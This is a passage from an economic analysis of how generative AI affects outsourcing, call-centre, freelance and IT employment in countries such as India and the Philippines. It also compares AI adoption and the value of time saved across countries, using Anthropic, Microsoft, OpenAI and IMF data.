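The change is much greater for people starting their careers. India's largest IT companies hired around 600,000 new graduates in the financial year 2022 and about 120,000 in 2025, a fall of 80%. The share of the industry's workers under 30 fell from 60% to 51% in three years.

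If total employment grew by 2% a year over those three years, the number of workers under 30 fell from about 3.3 million to just under 3 million, while the number aged 30 or over rose by roughly 650,000. Figures like these would result if employers were using AI to do junior programmers' work, but also if they hired too many people in 2022 and then stopped hiring, because those recruits would get older and nobody younger would replace them.

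The fall in graduate hiring is hard to interpret for the same reason. The 2022 figure comes from the height of the post-pandemic boom, when customers were moving their business online and IT companies were competing for staff. A fall to 120,000 would be modest if the same companies hired 150,000 graduates annually before the pandemic, but more serious if they hired 400,000.

### AI or the end of the hiring boom

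American job advertisements help to separate the two explanations, because researchers can compare occupations month by month. Hiring in general has slowed since late 2022, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), so a fall in advertisements for one occupation proves little on its own. Researchers need to check whether advertisements fell more for work that AI can do than for other work.

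*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by Liu, Wang and Yu, treats the release of ChatGPT as a shock that employers had not planned for. It compares job advertisements for occupations that AI could easily replace with those for less vulnerable ones, before and after the release. Advertisements for the vulnerable occupations fell by 12% relative to the others, and the gap reached 18% by the third year. The end of a hiring boom should have its largest effect early on, so the widening gap points towards AI as the cause.

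Evidence on junior staff is more contradictory. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Modestino and Cheng (2026) find that American vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release. Employers also began asking for more experience for jobs with the same title. Mechanical engineering had no such fall, so a general slump is an unlikely cause. But software companies had hired far more aggressively than engineering firms during the pandemic, and a correction would have affected their junior staff most.

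*Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) finds that junior job advertisements fell more than senior ones in occupations exposed to AI. The gap opened in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and did not change abruptly afterwards. Differences in how easily people could do the jobs remotely account for the effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT.

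Advertisements for junior jobs fell in the United States while India's large IT companies were hiring far fewer graduates. A shared cause, such as AI or weaker spending on software, fits both declines better than offshoring does. Companies can often send remote work abroad, so some of the American jobs could have gone to India, but if that were the main explanation, the Indian companies should have been hiring more graduates.

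Comparing many countries could test this more directly. *Who Takes the Hit?*, by Huang, Liu, Wang and Yu, examines how unevenly generative AI affects labour demand across countries. The World Bank lists it as a background paper for its *World Development Report 2026* (2026). If demand for customer service staff fell in the United States and rose in the Philippines, companies would be moving the work. If it fell in both, AI would be a more likely cause. Job advertisements are a less reliable measure of demand in poorer countries, where many employers recruit through referrals and walk-in interviews, so a difference between countries can also reflect how people find work.

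AI can also create jobs at the companies that use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) finds that companies need fewer people in occupations exposed to AI, but that those adopting it grow and hire more people overall, so the net effect on employment is modest. A country that exports office work cannot count on getting the new jobs. If an American insurer uses AI to process claims and grows as a result, the claims jobs may disappear in Manila while the new sales jobs appear in Ohio.

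The end of the boom probably explains much of the early fall in graduate hiring, and slower sales explain most of the decline in Philippine job gains. The American results make it likely that AI has added to both, but none of these studies can measure how much.

### The call-centre study

The best evidence on what AI does inside a call centre comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied about 5,000 customer support agents at one software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company gave the agents a tool that suggested replies to customers' messages, and agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Different groups got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting.

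Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour, according to the Straits Times article. Under Development reports that the newest workers improved by 34%, while the most skilled barely improved. The tool had learned from the company's past conversations, so it could pass on to beginners what good agents already knew.

Those gains strengthen the position of low-wage workers who use AI. A call centre can put new staff to work sooner, and the difference between a beginner and an experienced agent matters less, which helps countries with many young people but few experienced agents. The same gains also reduce the number of agents needed to handle a given number of calls. If each agent resolves 15% more issues an hour, a company with the same number of customers would need 13% fewer agents. If all its agents were beginners, it would need about 25% fewer.

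The study did not measure pay or the company's total hiring, so it cannot show which effect is larger. It also covers only one company and a tool built on a language model older than ChatGPT. That tool could only help human agents, whereas newer systems can answer customers on their own. The results are good evidence that AI makes human agents more productive, but little evidence of what happens once AI can handle the whole conversation.

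Fewer workers quit after they got the tool. The World Bank case study also reports that Philippine contact centres use AI to train agents faster and keep them longer. Lower turnover can reduce hiring even when employment doesn't fall. Suppose a call centre employs 1,000 people and replaces the 400 who leave each year. If AI makes the job less stressful and only 300 leave, hiring falls by a quarter although the centre still employs 1,000 people. Job gains measure the change in total employment, so they are a better sign of demand than the number of recruits.

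### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelance websites respond faster than call centres because clients hire for one job at a time, with no contract to end or office to close, and freelancers from all over the world compete for the same work. If AI has passed the export crossing for any task, the effect should appear on these websites first.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* compares freelancers on the website Upwork whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writers and editors, with freelancers in less affected occupations. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the affected group got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than the comparison group, and a strong record did not protect freelancers from these losses.

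Other measures changed more. Under Development reports that, within a year of the release, clients were advertising 20–33% fewer writing and translation jobs and offering translators on Upwork hourly rates more than a fifth lower. A quarter fewer jobs at hourly rates a fifth lower would cut clients' total spending by 40%, if each job took as long as before.

The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The Upwork study covers people who already had work on the site. A fall in postings also affects newcomers, who may never find a first client and so never appear in the earnings data. Established translators could have moved into tasks that AI does badly, such as legal documents, and kept most of their income.

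Lower freelance rates fit the idea that AI sets a ceiling on pay before it removes all the jobs. But these are small markets, and clients may also have moved work to other websites or cut spending after the pandemic. A call-centre worker on a monthly salary is better protected from pay cuts than a translator who agrees a new price for every document. Freelance rates are therefore a useful early indicator, but call-centre pay may fall less or more slowly.

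### The price of a resolved call

Outsourcing companies have traditionally charged by the hour. In *AI Pushes Philippine BPO Industry Beyond Hourly Billing*, Ammachchi (2026) reports that they usually charge $12 to $16 an hour for a Philippine agent. More contracts are now priced by results, such as resolved enquiries, and AI-assisted systems can reportedly handle an interaction for $0.50 to $1.50.

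Those figures come from PITON-Global, a firm that advises companies on outsourcing and has an interest in promoting new kinds of contract. Its main example is an online retailer with 1.2 million customer contacts a month. After the retailer changed its contract, its cost per resolved interaction fell from $4.80 to $1.20 within six months.

At $12 to $16 an hour, the old price paid for 18 to 24 minutes of an agent's time. The new price would pay for six minutes at most, even if the AI cost nothing. If every contact ended in a resolution, the retailer's monthly bill would have fallen from $5.76 million to $1.44 million. The outsourcing company would need four times as many contacts to earn what it did before, which is equivalent to adding three clients of the same size.

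AI already seems cheaper than Philippine staff for part of the work, although AI agents that click through office software still cost more than outsourced workers in India. A customer asking where a parcel is needs a short answer from one database, while someone disputing a bill may need an agent to read old emails, call a warehouse and decide whether to make an exception. AI therefore becomes cheaper than outsourced staff for one type of enquiry at a time, and a call centre can lose its simplest calls while its workforce is still growing.

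Cheaper calls do not always raise an outsourcing company's profits. The same vendor's investment in AI rose by 340%. *As AI Costs Rise, Value of “Labor Savings” Erodes* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported in August 2026 that AI bills were absorbing much of what outsourcing companies had saved on staff. Miki Furman, of the outsourcing company Call Force Global, said that for some kinds of work, AI now costs more than the labour it was meant to save. Others mentioned the costs of data preparation, security, and engineers to fix systems that fail on unusual cases.

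This is weak evidence on its own, because the article quotes executives and gives no accounts from an outsourcing company. One executive works for UiPath, which sells automation software. Another is a research head at Nvidia whose team spends more on computing than on staff, but that is little evidence of how the two costs compare in a call centre.

The complaint is plausible, though, especially where wages are low. If an AI system costs $5,000 a month to maintain, replacing two call-centre workers on the average American wage would cover it. At the bottom of the Philippine pay range, it would take 21. An outsourcing company in Manila might still have to buy the system if its clients refuse to pay the old price.

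### Two readings of the same figures

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping the industry grow. Rogelberg reports that Slok compares it to coal in the 19th century, when more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people used more coal. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If each call costs less, companies may offer support in more languages, stay open at night or answer customers they used to ignore.

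As in Bangladesh's garment industry, though, jobs grow only if the volume of work rises faster than each worker's output. If a tool raises each worker's output by 15%, a call centre has to handle at least 15% more enquiries to keep all its staff. If AI resolves three-quarters of enquiries on its own, the centre needs four times as many. A 15% increase is easy to imagine, but a fourfold increase would require customers to have a great many questions that companies currently leave unanswered.

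Slok also argues that large-scale displacement would first raise unemployment in India and the Philippines, where it has fallen since 2021. But unemployment is too broad a measure to reveal job losses in one industry. Digital services exports provide only about 3.7% of Philippine jobs, according to the World Bank case study, so the industry could lose a tenth of its workforce and raise the national unemployment rate by less than half a percentage point. The pandemic had also made the Philippine rate unusually high in 2021.

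Punongbayan is more cautious. He argues that lower costs could bring Philippine companies new clients, and that staff using AI could move into healthcare administration, financial analysis or the supervision of automated systems. But he accepts that demand might rise only a little, and that companies would then need fewer people. He also points to an American study of payroll data in which workers aged 22 to 25 fell behind in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. If AI takes over the simple tasks that recruits used to learn on, the industry could eventually run short of experienced staff.

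Under Development treats slower hiring as the early warning. Employers usually find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone, so total employment can keep growing for years after they have begun to need fewer people. AI also puts pressure on pay. A client who can get an enquiry resolved by AI for $1.20 has little reason to renew a contract at $4.80, and the outsourcing company may respond by freezing wages long before it closes an office. In a poor country that hopes to grow through exports, an industry that keeps its staff but hires few new people does little to move others out of low-paid work.

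The best evidence for Slok's view is total employment, which was still rising in 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. But revenue growth has also slowed, which is odd if cheaper service is creating a surge in demand, unless prices have fallen steeply. Under Development has better evidence on freelance work and new graduates than on call centres, where there is little data on pay. Two-thirds of Philippine digital services exporters told the World Bank that they were using AI, but only a quarter had seen a change in the kinds of jobs they offered. So most of the industry's work had probably not reached the export crossing by the end of 2025, although parts of translation, writing and simple customer service had.

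### Data that would settle the dispute

Revenue and headcount do not show which of the two readings is right, because both figures combine changes in price with changes in the amount of work. It would help most to know how many enquiries outsourcing companies resolve, with and without a person, and the price of each. If the number doubled while prices halved, revenue would not change, but Slok would be right that demand had grown.

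Several other figures should move in different directions depending on the cause:

| Measure | Cheaper service expands demand | AI replaces workers | Only the hiring boom has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries resolved | Rise quickly | Rise, but people handle fewer of them | Rise slowly |
| Pay for new staff, compared with other office jobs | Steady or higher | Lower, mostly where AI does well | Recovers as hiring does |
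| Entry-level hiring for simple chats and for complex calls | Rises for both | Falls much further for simple chats | Falls for both |
| Hiring when clients start spending more | Rises | Stays low | Rises |

Researchers need a longer record of graduate hiring. Companies would have to publish how many people they hired and how many left each year since about 2015, by age and experience, so that researchers could compare 2026 with a normal year instead of with the boom. The figures should also show how many staff are on floating status and how many hours people actually work.

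Researchers would also need to know where the work goes when a client ends a contract. If a client moves 500 jobs from Manila to Texas, or to a cheaper call centre in another country, Philippine figures look the same as if it had replaced those workers with AI. In the United States, a bill called the Keep Call Centers in America Act and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, are meant to discourage offshoring. Clients may already be delaying expansion in the Philippines because of them.

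## Which countries use AI and for what

People in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones. This could be because AI becomes cheaper than local workers in rich countries first, but rich countries also have more office workers, better internet connections and more of their records on computers, any of which could produce the same gap. Most of the data come from chatbots that many people use for free, so the price of AI compared with local wages cannot explain the whole gap.

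### Claude use and national income

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by country and by task. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, took a million conversations from one week in August 2025, located each by its internet address and calculated

usage index = country's share of conversations ÷ country's share of the working-age population

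An index of 1 means that a country's share of Claude conversations equals its share of the working-age population in the comparison. India had 7.2% of the conversations and an index of 0.27, which implies that it has about 27% of that population. Its population share is so high because the comparison leaves out China, where Anthropic does not operate.

| Country | Usage index, August 2025 |
|---|---|
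| Israel | 7.00 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| United States | 3.62 |
| United Kingdom | 2.67 |
| France | 1.94 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 |

Americans had 13 times as many conversations with Claude per working-age person as Indians and 18 times as many as Nigerians. Across countries, use was 0.7% higher for each 1% increase in GDP per working-age person. At that rate, a country ten times richer than another would use Claude five times as much per person.

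AI use does not suddenly take off at a particular income level. The wage at which AI becomes cheaper than a local worker differs by task, so use should rise gradually with wages. The pattern within the United States is harder to explain. Use rose by 1.8% for each 1% rise in a state's GDP per person, even though Claude costs the same in every state and wages differ much less between states than between countries. Income there probably reflects other differences between states, such as the kinds of jobs people do.

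The sample also covers only free accounts and individual subscriptions. Neither kind of user pays more for an extra task, since subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. When an extra task is free, AI is worth using at any wage as long as checking its answer takes less time than doing the work. Low wages could still reduce use by making phones, mobile data and subscriptions harder to afford.

The newest report in the series, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), concentrates on when and how people use Claude rather than on use per person in each country. According to a separate Anthropic brief, India accounted for 5.8% of conversations in November 2025, second only to the United States. If India's share of the population in the comparison had not changed since August, its index had fallen to about 0.22. Indians were not necessarily using Claude less, because use may have grown faster elsewhere.

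### Counting people instead of conversations

Microsoft publishes a different measure, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a quarter. Its September 2026 report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter, with 28.8% in the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South.

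By this measure, the rate of AI use in rich countries is less than twice that in poor ones, whereas the Claude index puts the United States at 13 times India's level. The results differ partly because averages over large groups of countries hide the extremes, and partly because the measures count different things. Microsoft's measure counts someone who asks one question a quarter the same as someone who uses AI all day. If 30% of adults in a rich country use AI and have 60 conversations each, while 15% of adults in a poor country use it and have ten each, the rich country has twice as many users per adult but 12 times as many conversations per adult.

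AI adoption in Microsoft's ranking does not follow income closely. The United Arab Emirates is first, with more than 70%, and Singapore is second, with 64.3%. France is fourth, with 49.6% (Rakt, 2026, *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA*), while the United States, where people earn more, is 21st, with 33%. Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, had 13.4%, below the average for the Global South, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

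Companies also disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up. Microsoft found that the gap between the Global North and South had widened, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania are closing the gap in ChatGPT messages per person, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbing furthest in the second quarter of 2026.

AI use can grow proportionally faster in poor countries than in rich ones while the gap between them widens. For example, if use rose from 30% to 33% of people in rich countries and from 15% to 17% in poor ones, the gap would grow from 15 to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also publishes ranks. These show which countries have overtaken others, but not by how much. Australia is among the countries it highlights for moving up, so gains in Oceania are not necessarily gains for poor countries. OpenAI's *Signals individual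 data*, updated in October 2026, leaves out business accounts and its coding tool Codex, where people are most likely to be doing paid work.

### Handing over whole tasks

Appel and colleagues call it automation when a user gives Claude a task and takes the result, and augmentation when the user works through the task with Claude by asking questions and revising drafts. They found more automation in countries that use Claude less, possibly in part because those countries use it for different work. In India, for example, coding makes up over half of all use, compared with about a third worldwide.

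To allow for this, Appel and colleagues calculated how much automation each country would have if its users did every task the way users worldwide do it. Low-use countries still had more automation than predicted. For each extra point on the usage index, the automation share was about three percentage points lower.

The June 2026 report repeats this finding and adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Respondents' estimates of the share of their work that AI could do on its own were about ten percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. The respondents were not typical workers, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women.

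A simple wage threshold predicts the opposite: firms in low-wage countries should give AI a smaller part of each task, as in Li and colleagues' model of partial automation. Several things could explain why users in poorer countries hand over more instead:

- They may pay nothing for an extra task, so they have no computing cost to save by doing part of the work themselves.
- They may be an unusual minority. Appel and colleagues suggest that early adopters everywhere may prefer to delegate.
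- They may be doing export work. A programmer in Bangalore whose customer is in Chicago appears in the data as an Indian user, but local wages are not what the customer would otherwise pay.
- They may have nobody else to ask. An accountant might want help with one difficult entry, while a shopkeeper who has never had an accountant might ask for a full set of accounts.

The last explanation changes the cost comparison. If the shopkeeper cannot find an accountant she can afford, her choice is between AI and no accountant, and a low average wage is little help in predicting whether she will use AI.

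Automation in this sense also doesn't necessarily replace anyone. A student who pastes in an essay question and copies out the answer counts as automating a task. Data on paid business use would be more informative, but Anthropic's August 2025 data does not break business use down by country. In that data, 77% of the work that companies sent to Claude through their own software was automated, compared with about half of chatbot conversations.

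### What saved time is worth at local wages

The July 2026 working paper by Fan and Nguyen, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published, combines Claude data with local wages. For each task in each country it calculates

value of time saved = conversations × hours saved per conversation × local hourly wage

and adds up the results. The wages are ILO averages for broad occupation groups, and the main estimate covers 86 countries with about two-thirds of the world's GDP. Modifying software, for example, takes an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. The 3.24 hours saved are worth about $165 at an American computing wage of $50.89 an hour, and would be worth $16 where programmers earned a tenth as much.

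The total is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the 86 countries' GDP. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of conversations, which no company publishes. Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users and assume that half of them are active on a given day and have three conversations each. This gives about 200 million Claude conversations a week, or 800 million across all AI systems if Claude has a quarter of the market, as they assume.

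| Claude conversations a week | Claude's share of the market | Value of time saved in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 35% | $1.6 trillion |
| 200 million | 25% | $2.7 trillion |
| 250 million | 15% | $6.1 trillion |

The low and high figures go with a central estimate of $2.9 trillion in the paper's appendix. The same assumptions would give a low figure of $1.4 trillion and a high figure of $5.6 trillion for a central estimate of $2.7 trillion.

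Even this wide range may be too narrow. The 25% share is based on Claude's position among businesses and programmers, but the conversations come from a consumer product with 3–4% of chatbot web traffic. With a 4% share, the estimate would be about $17 trillion, more than a fifth of the 86 countries' GDP. Fan and Nguyen chose the higher share because Claude's users do more professional work than most chatbot users.

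The value of each conversation also looks high. A total of $2.7 trillion a year, spread over 800 million conversations a week, is about $65 of labour saved per conversation. The hours saved are Claude's own estimates. Using the lowest or highest of those estimates changes the total only to $2.5 trillion or $2.9 trillion, but this tests for random error and would miss a tendency to overstate every saving.

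Anthropic's June report classes about 35% of conversations as personal on weekdays and almost half at weekends. Fan and Nguyen's data still match about 96% of classified conversations to an occupation, so someone who asks for a workout plan may count as saving a fitness trainer's time. They describe their total as an indication of the value of saved time, not an estimate of extra GDP, and they don't subtract what users pay for AI. But they leave out businesses that use AI through their own software. They estimate that including these businesses could add about $1.1 trillion from Anthropic's customers alone.

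The comparison between countries is more reliable than the total, because errors in the number of conversations affect every country alike. The time saved was worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income ones and 0.1% in low-income ones. The difference comes mainly from people in poorer countries saving fewer hours. Lower wages reduce the dollar value of each hour saved there, but GDP per person is lower too. If wages were in proportion to GDP per person, the same number of hours saved per person would be worth the same share of GDP in every country.

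### Which workers save the time

Fan and Nguyen also measure who uses AI within each country. They rank nine occupation groups by local pay and compare each group's share of the time saved with its share of employment. Their concentration index is close to 1 if almost all the time saved is in the best-paid work, 0 if it is spread in proportion to employment, and negative if it is mostly in low-paid work.

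In February 2026, the concentration index for AI use was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Even in the United States, professionals are 23% of workers but account for 84% of the time AI saves. AI use is slowly becoming less concentrated. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months.

A high value can reflect a country's mix of jobs more than its use of AI. If all recorded use falls in one occupation group, the formula reduces to

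index = 2 × the group's midpoint in the pay ranking − 1

where the midpoint runs from 0 for the lowest-paid worker to 1 for the highest-paid. If professionals are the best-paid 4% of workers, their midpoint is 0.98 and the index is 0.96. If they are the best-paid 20%, the midpoint is 0.9 and the index is 0.8, although in both countries only professionals use AI.

Small samples probably push the index up further in countries with few users. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides any task with fewer than 15 conversations in a country. Programming is common enough to reach that threshold almost anywhere, but rarer tasks, such as drafting a sales letter, may disappear in a small sample. In the country data Fan and Nguyen used, 29% of conversations had no task listed, mostly for this reason. In 20 of the 81 countries they could follow throughout, every conversation they could classify fell into a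 single occupation group.

Tanzania's use is probably still highly concentrated, because most Tanzanians do farm, service or manual work that a chatbot can do little to speed up. But its figure of 0.98 is only a rough estimate. Claude has also attracted more programmers than its competitors, so ChatGPT data might show a wider range of workers.

### What AI could do in each country

Exposure measures estimate which work technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Most give an occupation the same score in every country. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed in a country if existing technology could take over a significant part of it there, at acceptable quality and cost.

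The share of tasks exposed to automation ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and over 70% in the richest. The rest could be automated with machinery or with software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program. The gap in AI exposure between poor and rich countries is larger when measured as a share of all tasks. For example, if 10% of tasks were exposed in a poor country and 50% in a rich one, AI would be central to 3.5% of all tasks in the poor country and 35% in the rich one.

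A country can have high exposure to AI and still use it little. A customs office may have all its forms in a database and still employ clerks to read them, because nobody has bought the software to do it. China has the highest exposure of any country but does not appear in the Claude data.

The ratings do give some information about AI use. In 19 of the 23 countries in Eurostat's data, adding them to fixed scores and measures of readiness improved predictions of how many firms use AI. After allowing for income, internet use and region, a larger share of ChatGPT and Claude conversations were for work in countries with higher AI exposure (correlations of 0.47 for ChatGPT and 0.50 for Claude). The correlations between exposure and total use were much weaker.

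But the data on firms' use of AI come from Europe and provide little evidence about the poorest countries, where the ratings matter most. For those countries, the model rated a task as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones in 43% of its judgements. That distinction may reflect general assumptions about poor countries. A second model's ratings of whether a task was exposed matched the first's in only 75% of cases.

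The definition also includes cost, so the model could have rated a task as unexposed because local wages are low. The Atlas therefore cannot separate wages from other barriers. Its results do match the Claude data on one point. Garg and colleagues found that AI exposure in low- and middle-income countries mostly involves replacing labour rather than assisting it.

### Connections, language, records and rules

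AI needs electricity and an internet connection, and both are less reliable in poor countries. Income and internet use were the best predictors of exposure in the Atlas, but Fan and Nguyen found that internet use did not predict the value of time saved relative to GDP after they controlled for income, regulation and other differences. A connection is not enough to make people use AI, since almost everyone in the Global North has one but fewer than a third of working-age people there use generative AI.

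Language could affect AI use beyond the higher token cost of some languages. Models give less informed answers about laws, school curricula and business practices that people have mostly written about in languages with little training data. Fan and Nguyen give this as the reason why AI use spread to lower-paid occupations faster in countries where English is an official language. The effect was small. Their concentration index fell by 0.004 more every three months in these countries than elsewhere, and at that rate it would take more than six years for the difference to reach 0.1. The difference could also come from other things these countries have in common, such as outsourcing industries that serve American and British customers.

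A lack of digital records may be a larger obstacle for businesses. Appel and colleagues compared tasks that companies gave Claude and found that tasks with 1% more input had only 0.38% more output. If the same relationship held at that scale, a task with twice as much output would need about six times as much input. A clinic with a database can easily supply that much input, but one with paper files has to pay someone to type them in first.

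In Fan and Nguyen's analysis, an IMF score for how well a country's rules prepare it for AI predicted the value of time saved relative to GDP better than any other factor. Once they accounted for the score and the other differences between countries, higher income no longer predicted a higher value. This doesn't rule out wages as the cause, because countries with high scores are usually rich, and a comparison of 86 countries can't reliably separate the effects of two things that rise together. The score may also reflect competent government in general more than anything specific to AI.

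Weaker rules could speed up adoption by allowing uses of AI that rich countries block. Daniel Björkegren's *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* cites a proposed New York law that would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licence. In countries with fewer such rules, however, residents may have little protection if medical AI makes a mistake.

### Few office workers to adopt AI

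Björkegren's main argument is that a country with few office workers has few jobs to add AI to, even if those workers are as keen to use it as office workers elsewhere. Current AI needs a lot of human guidance, so firms mostly give it to people who already do office work, which Björkegren calls grafting. Managers, technicians and other professionals make up 41% of workers in high-income countries but less than 10% in low- and middle-income ones.

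This alone could produce a gap about as large as Microsoft's. Suppose that 60% of office workers and 10% of everyone else use AI in every country:

| | High-income country | Low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers, share of all workers | 41% | 10% |
| AI users among office workers | 60% | 60% |
| AI users among other workers | 10% | 10% |
| AI users among all workers | 31% | 15% |

The rich country has twice as many users per worker, even though nobody in either country has compared the price of AI with a wage. But the job mix cannot explain the whole gap in Claude use. If only office workers used Claude, and used it at the same rate everywhere, people in the rich country would have about four times as many conversations each as people in the poor country. The actual gap between the United States and India is more than three times as large.

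Low wages may also partly explain why a country has few office workers, since both result from low productivity. But a lack of office workers limits AI use in a different way from AI that costs more than local labour. A fall in the price of AI would immediately make it cheaper than local workers for more tasks, whereas training accountants and engineers takes years.

Björkegren thinks more capable AI could weaken this barrier. If it could do a whole job with little guidance, people with less education might use it to plan a marketing campaign or design a product, work they could never have hired a professional to do. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so the potential demand for medical advice is large. He doubts the benefits would be equally large everywhere, because small farmers with access to millions of data scientists would still lack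 other things they need. Even fully automated services would probably need some experts to oversee them, and those experts may be available only in wealthier developing countries such as Brazil and India.

### How long earlier technologies took to spread

New technologies usually reach different places at very different times. Economists such as Comin and Hobijn (*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, 2010) have studied these delays across countries, but delays can be long even within a rich country. Appel and colleagues note that electricity reached American farm households more than 30 years after it reached the cities. The first mass-market personal computer came out in 1981, but most American homes didn't have a personal computer until 20 years later.

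Farms got electricity late mainly because reaching a few customers required building power lines over long distances, rather than because wages were low. Chatbots can use existing phones and networks, which is one reason AI spread as far in two years as the internet did in about five.

Use by individuals may be a poor guide to use by firms. In 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, but only 9.7% of American firms reported using it to produce goods or services. The surveys asked different questions, and a few large firms employ many people, but part of the difference probably comes from staff using chatbots on their own initiative. By contrast, a firm that wants AI to process its invoices has to connect it to its accounts, change its procedures and train people.

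Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. If that continues, AI would become cheaper than local workers for a typical task in Rwanda less than two years after it did in the United States. Rwandan firms could easily take longer than that to digitise their records. Wages might therefore determine which countries start using AI first, while slower changes in infrastructure and skills might determine when the others catch up.

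### How to isolate the effect of wages

The cutoff formula depends on the wage divided by the price of computing, so halving the price should have the same effect on use as doubling the wage. Researchers could therefore measure how much use responds to price and work out how much of the gap in use between countries could be due to wages.

The closest available estimate is for tasks rather than countries. Appel and colleagues found that companies used Claude 0.29% less for a task that cost 1% more than a similar one. If use responded just as weakly to wages, a tenfold difference in wages would produce a twofold difference in use. In the Claude data, a tenfold difference in income goes with a fivefold difference in use, so something else would have to explain most of the gap. This is only a rough guide, because tasks that cost more may also be more valuable, and they describe their estimate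 as preliminary.

A better test would follow countries before and after a price cut. Suppose the cost of having AI do an hour of human work falls from $5 to $3. Firms that pay workers $30 an hour were already saving money by using AI, and firms that pay $2 still would not, so most of the new use should come from places where workers cost between $3 and $5. If use jumped only in those places, wages would be the likely reason, because electricity, language and regulation do not change on the day of a price cut. Researchers would need to study a price cut on an existing model, because a new model is usually better as well as cheaper.

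Exchange rates offer another way to test how price affects AI use. The rupee's fall in the year to July 2026 made services priced in dollars about 11% more expensive in India without directly changing wages set in rupees. Researchers could compare Indian firms' use of AI with that of similar firms in a country whose currency held steady. If use responded to price as weakly as Appel and colleagues found, it would fall by only about 3% in India, so the test would need a lot of data.

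Comparing firms in the same city would remove many of the other differences. A bank and a small shop in Nairobi have the same power grid, laws and languages but may pay their clerks very different wages. The bank probably also has better records, so researchers would have to compare firms with similar computer systems.

All these tests need records of paid business use by country, task and price. Anthropic and OpenAI have these records for their own customers, but the country data they publish mainly cover individuals, many of whom pay nothing.

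## Bargaining power, dependence and policy choices

When foreign customers can replace a country's workers with AI, the country loses some of its influence over the price of the work it still sells. AI Frontiers argues that low-wage countries could lose this bargaining power without gaining any from AI, because they own few of the models, chips and data centres. Their firms would depend on a few foreign companies and on the governments that regulate those companies.

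### What a seller of labour can bargain with

A seller can raise its price only up to the cost of the buyer's next-best option. Suppose an American insurer pays $10 an hour to have claims processed in low-wage countries and would pay $40 at home. If all of those countries added a $5 export tax, the insurer would still save $25 an hour, so it would probably keep buying. If AI could do the same hour of work for $12, the insurer would switch rather than pay $15, and the countries could charge a tax of no more than $2.

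AI Frontiers expects countries that make AI to keep more policy options, because they can use some of the gains from AI to support people who lose their jobs. A country that only buys AI would have to fund that support while its exports shrank.

However, the $5 tax works only if every low-wage country charges it, and these countries compete for the same customers. If the Philippines alone had taxed its call centres before AI, clients could have moved to India. A single outsourcing country therefore never had much of this kind of leverage, and it stands to lose mainly income.

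Tshilidzi Marwala goes further in the United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide* (2026), arguing that comparative advantage no longer gives poor countries a way into world trade because access to AI now matters more. But the example of claims and tyres showed that a country still has something to sell when AI undercuts its main export, although its workers may earn much less. Marwala argues more convincingly that a small exporter may lose access to a rich market because it cannot afford the lawyers and tests needed to prove that its AI product meets the rules.

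### Minerals, electricity and a large market

Some poorer countries have things that AI companies need. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes emerging economies as increasingly important partners, consumers and suppliers in AI. How much leverage that gives them depends on what they supply.

Suppose a $1 billion data centre contains $2 million of a country's metal. If the country doubled its price, the data centre would cost only 0.2% more, so the buyer would probably pay. But the country would earn $2 million extra at most. Refusing to sell would do buyers more damage, though they could use stockpiles while they looked for other mines. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the suspension with quotas. The price more than doubled within a year. But most cobalt goes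 into batteries, so the restrictions gave Congo more leverage over makers of cars and phones than over AI companies.

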